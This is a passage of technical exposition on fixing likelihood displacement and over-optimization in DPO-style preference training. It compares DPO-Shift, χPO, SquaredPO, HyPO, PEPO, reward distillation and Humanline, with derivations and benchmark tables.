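| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.009 |

With all three corrections, the near policy has a lower loss than the far one, but only the supervised term rules out the collapsed policy. The other two corrections are inside the logistic function, where a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh them. Collapse still minimizes the loss under those two, so their benefit must come from steering training away from it.

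In the one-step formula for displacement, a DPO-Shift update moves the parameters along $g_w-f g_l$, so the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-f\,g_w\!\cdot g_l$. A smaller $f$ makes this change more positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, as Yang and colleagues found for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. But a smaller $f$ also tends to reduce the gap between the two responses. Compared with DPO, the gap changes by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$, which was negative for 81.7% of the pairs. When $f$ was raised to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

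DPO-Shift clearly reduces displacement. With $f=0.95$, the model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. That corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token instead of 5%. But the scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a model grades from 1 to 10, hardly moved:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
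| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The setting that cut perplexity by three quarters did not change one model's score and slightly lowered the other's, so most of the displacement in these runs was probably benign. Yang and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO when $f$ is close to 1, but they showed their judge the dataset's preferred response and told it to consider how close each answer came to it, which favours a method designed to keep such responses probable.

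The supervised term has a stronger theoretical case. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a guarantee for it that requires the data to cover the target policy, but not every other policy. The proof needs supervised examples from a distribution that the preference data cover well, and the paper suggests using the preferred responses. The drawback is that the term trains the policy to imitate those examples. On a single pair, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response, so it also suppresses any better answer missing from the dataset. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, CHES filtering worked better than an added supervised term.

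### A heavier penalty on large probability ratios

Another diagnosis blames the KL penalty itself. Let $t=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(t)\big]$$

and KL is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. Replacing KL with another member changes the implicit reward in the DPO loss from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative. The rest of the loss stays the same.

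Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add the chi-squared divergence, with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, to KL. To see why this helps, let $e$ be the error in a response's estimated reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[t]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the error on the data, which training can make small. The factor before it bounds how much moving to the new policy can magnify that error. The chi-squared divergence equals $\tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[t]-1)$, so it penalizes the magnification directly. KL averages only $\log t$, so it can stay moderate while $t$ becomes very large. This is why Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty has no useful guarantee if the data cover only the target policy.

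The difference is large in the earlier example of a bizarre response that the reference policy gives once in a million samples and whose reward is 15 too high. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives that response 77% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the optimum satisfies $t+\log t=16$, so $t$ is about 13 and the response appears about 13 times in a million. However, the combined penalty would keep the response just as rare if it really deserved that reward.

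The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), has a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the target policy alone and assumes that the reference policy generated the pairs. In the restatement by Barla, Nevali and colleagues (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026), the number of pairs needed grows linearly with the coverage constant if the developer knows it when setting the penalty, and with its square otherwise.

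On a finite dataset, χPO's extra protection depends on whether probabilities rise or fall. Its implicit reward is $\beta(t+\log t)$. If a labelled response loses most of its probability, $t$ is close to zero, so the loss is almost the same as DPO's. Under χPO, the collapsed policy in the Paris example still has a loss of only 0.007.

### A condition for resisting displacement

A different property of $f$ matters for displacement. The loss contains only labelled responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that this loss is consistent with two problems, the intended one and another in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

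In the second problem, a policy can reduce its penalty by moving each labelled response to the ratio $t$ at which $f$ is lowest. For KL, that ratio is $1/e$ (about 0.37), where $t\log t$ is negative. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every labelled one, the optimum gives each labelled response at most 37% of its reference probability. For χPO, the limit is 57%. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at $t=1$ or above.

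They also show that $f$ need not be convex, although earlier work had required it. For well-behaved functions, the DPO derivation is valid if and only if $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, which keeps every response's probability positive at the optimum. Chi-squared alone doesn't meet this condition, so χPO needs the KL term as well.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with all three losses, using standard DPO settings. The last three columns give win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

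| Method | Implicit reward, divided by $\beta$ | $f$ lowest at | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log t$ | $t=0.37$ | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | $t+\log t$ | $t=0.57$ | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | $(\log t)/t$ | $t=1$ | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

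The methods rank in the order the theory predicts, but SquaredPO never did noticeably better than the starting model. This may be because its implicit reward, $(\log t)/t$, rises only until $t=e$, about 2.7, then falls, so the loss does not reward making a preferred response more than 2.7 times as probable as before. For the rejected response, a small drop in probability creates a wide margin, after which the updates shrink. SquaredPO may therefore avoid over-optimization mainly by changing the policy very little. DPO did about as well when stopped after one pass, and the three methods were nearly level at that point on two general chat benchmarks.

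Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for resisting displacement. Meeting it removes one cause of falling probabilities for the labelled responses but does nothing to raise them. By their theorem, even with the minimum at $t=1$, these probabilities cannot exceed their reference values.

### Penalizing what the policy generates

All the losses so far see only the labelled responses. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, also uses responses that the policy generates during training:

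$$L_{\text{HyPO}}(\theta)=L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each update, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and these samples provide an estimate of the reverse KL without anyone having to judge them. If the policy starts repeating "Paris" far more often than the reference policy does, the repetition soon appears in the samples and the penalty pushes its probability back down. In the one-pair example, suppose training has driven the probability of the countryside response almost to zero. DPO then favors no particular split of the remaining probability, whereas the KL term is lowest when the other two responses keep their original proportions, 96% for Notre-Dame and 4% for the repetition.

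Other methods add forward KL, which takes less compute to estimate but increases only slightly when a policy makes a rare response common. The policy that gives the one-in-a-million response 77% of the time has a forward KL of about 1.5 and a reverse KL of about 10.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
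|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain for the smaller model is less certain, because the standard deviation of win rates between runs was about 2.5 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it, to 8.09.

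The extra samples carry no information about the judges' preferences, so these results support the view that DPO fails partly because nothing constrains the policy's own outputs. They don't show that the constraint has to use fresh samples, because a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ or fewer updates would also have ended with a lower KL. Only a comparison at equal KL, like the one Tang and colleagues made between online and offline training, would separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a lower KL.

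HyPO also did worse than PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't explain every benefit of online RLHF. They suggest that a learned reward function may generalize better, which Lin and colleagues' tests also indicate.

### Requiring several models to agree

χPO and the supervised term lose their guarantees when the developer doesn't know how the data arose, as with UltraFeedback, whose responses partly come from proprietary models. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this case. The idea is that models trained on different parts of the data should agree about responses the data support and disagree about the rest.

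PEPO splits the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small sets of added parameters. The loss for each is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\lambda)$, where the positive $\lambda$ makes the policy settle for a smaller reward gap. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell}\ \pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}$$

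The term $\zeta^\ell(x)$ is the member's average log-ratio to the reference policy over the responses to prompt $x$ in the other subsets. It corrects for a member that has raised or lowered the probabilities of all the labelled responses to that prompt together.

Suppose training on two subsets produces the near policy and the far policy from the Paris example. Without the correction, taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.09 for Notre-Dame, 0.01 for the countryside and 0.02 for the repetition, which rescale to 75%, 8% and 17%. With the correction, the result is exactly the near policy if the other subset contains the same two responses. The correction cannot be computed for a new prompt, because it has no labelled responses. Taking the minimum also would not have helped if both policies had drifted towards the repetition.

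The system can sample from the final distribution even though computing the probability of every response is infeasible. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the lowest probability any member assigns it falls below that member's own. The more the members' probabilities differ, the longer this takes. For their large experiments, Barla and colleagues instead take the minimum at each token, which is faster but only approximates the policy in the theorem.

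The theorem gives the same kind of guarantee as χPO without requiring knowledge of the data's source. But it covers only the *tabular* case, in which every response has its own parameter, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires an ensemble of size $\tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With $10^{470}$ responses, that is more than 7,500 models, while the experiments used two or three.

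Those experiments trained on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not find the best one. At the best checkpoint of each method, the win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts were:

| Model | DPO with supervised term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
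| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

This is good evidence that offline pairs contain more information than DPO extracts from them. It is less clear whether caution explains the gain, since combining models often helps just by averaging out their individual errors. A practical drawback is that PEPO outputs a rule for combining several models, which a developer can't use as the starting point for another stage of training.

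Fisch and colleagues apply caution to the rewards. Their *reward distillation* first fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards matches the reward model's gap:

$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

Reward model distillation addresses the unbounded growth of the margin when each pair has only one label. Like IPO, it gives the margin a finite target, but the target varies with the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. A more conservative version uses several reward models in case any one of them is wrong. The basic loss still doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset. For example, if the reward model's gap is 0.22 and $\beta=0.1$, the near and far policies both have zero loss.

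### Moving the reference policy

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) make the boldest claim for fixed data in *Humanline*, arguing that the distinction between online and offline data is incidental. They start from prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and might treat a 20% chance of winning \$100 as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues propose that people misjudge the probabilities of a language model's responses in the same way, and that training should use responses in proportion to these perceived probabilities. On-policy samples match those proportions more closely than another model's responses do, but the right selection from any dataset could then work equally well.

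In practice, Humanline makes two changes to a loss such as DPO's:

- Every $k$ updates, it replaces the reference policy with the trained policy as it stood just before the latest update.
- It limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before computing the loss. Tokens whose probability has changed by more than a factor of about 4.5 since the last replacement stop influencing the update.

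With the first change and $k=1$, the implicit rewards return to nearly zero after every update, so the pairs keep close to their full weight. But nothing ties the policy to the model it started from, so the method no longer optimizes the RLHF objective with a fixed reference policy, and the equivalence theorem doesn't apply to its result.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct offline on other models' responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The online runs used the same source of prompts, the same reward model for labels and about the same number of pairs. With DPO, GRPO and a third loss, KTO, online training achieved 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline win rate on AlpacaEval. The Humanline versions, trained on the offline pairs, matched the online results. Humanline GRPO took less than a sixth of the online training time, but about twice as long as ordinary offline training. The online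 GRPO runs compared only two responses per prompt, so they did not test the method at full strength.

The experiments support the method more than its basis in prospect theory. Most of the gain came from replacing the reference policy, and clipping, which Liu and colleagues derive from prospect theory, closed the remaining gap. One step in their derivation is also weak. Human perception corresponds to a random acceptance threshold with a parameter between 0 and 1, but they recover clipping by letting that parameter grow without limit. They acknowledge that prospect theory comes from experiments with money and may not apply to text.

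A simpler possible explanation is that part of the online advantage in this experiment came from updating the reference policy. The online runs replaced the reference every 32 updates, when they sampled new responses, while the ordinary offline runs kept the original reference. This can't fully explain the online advantage elsewhere, because online DPO still far outperformed offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs, where the reference stayed fixed.

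How well Humanline works also depends on the dataset. Training on the quarter of the pairs with the lowest average token log-probability under the starting model gave clearly worse results than training on the rest, consistent with Tang and colleagues' tests of fixed datasets.

The mathematics experiment tests a weaker claim, because it did not keep the dataset fixed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO. They drew new answers every 64 updates instead of every update, and drew 64 times as many each time. A run of 1,600 updates therefore included about 25 rounds of new answers, each checked for correctness. Ordinary GRPO got worse on this schedule, but the Humanline version reached 59.3% accuracy on Math500, the same as online training. Replacing the reference at every update made training collapse in this experiment, so Liu and colleagues replaced it every 12 to 24 updates.

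Humanline shows that offline training can match online training without new samples, at least for open-ended requests and responses that have fairly high probability under the starting model. It does this partly by imitating online training: it updates the reference policy along with the trained one and ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too fast. In mathematics, it still needs new samples, but fewer of them.

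### What each correction needs besides the pairs

| Extra input | Corrections |
|---|---|
| No new samples | Supervised term, DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift, χPO, SquaredPO, PEPO, Humanline on a fixed dataset |
| Samples without labels | HyPO (from the current policy), forward-KL penalties (from the reference policy) |
| Scores | Reward distillation (for responses already in the dataset), Humanline in mathematics (for new answers) |

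IPO, CHES filtering and AuxDPO (the repair for policies that can't express the reward) also belong in the first row. The two entries in the last row need different kinds of scores. Reward distillation gets its scores from a model fitted to the old pairs, so those scores only extrapolate from the existing labels. Checking new answers in mathematics, however, adds information that the dataset doesn't contain.
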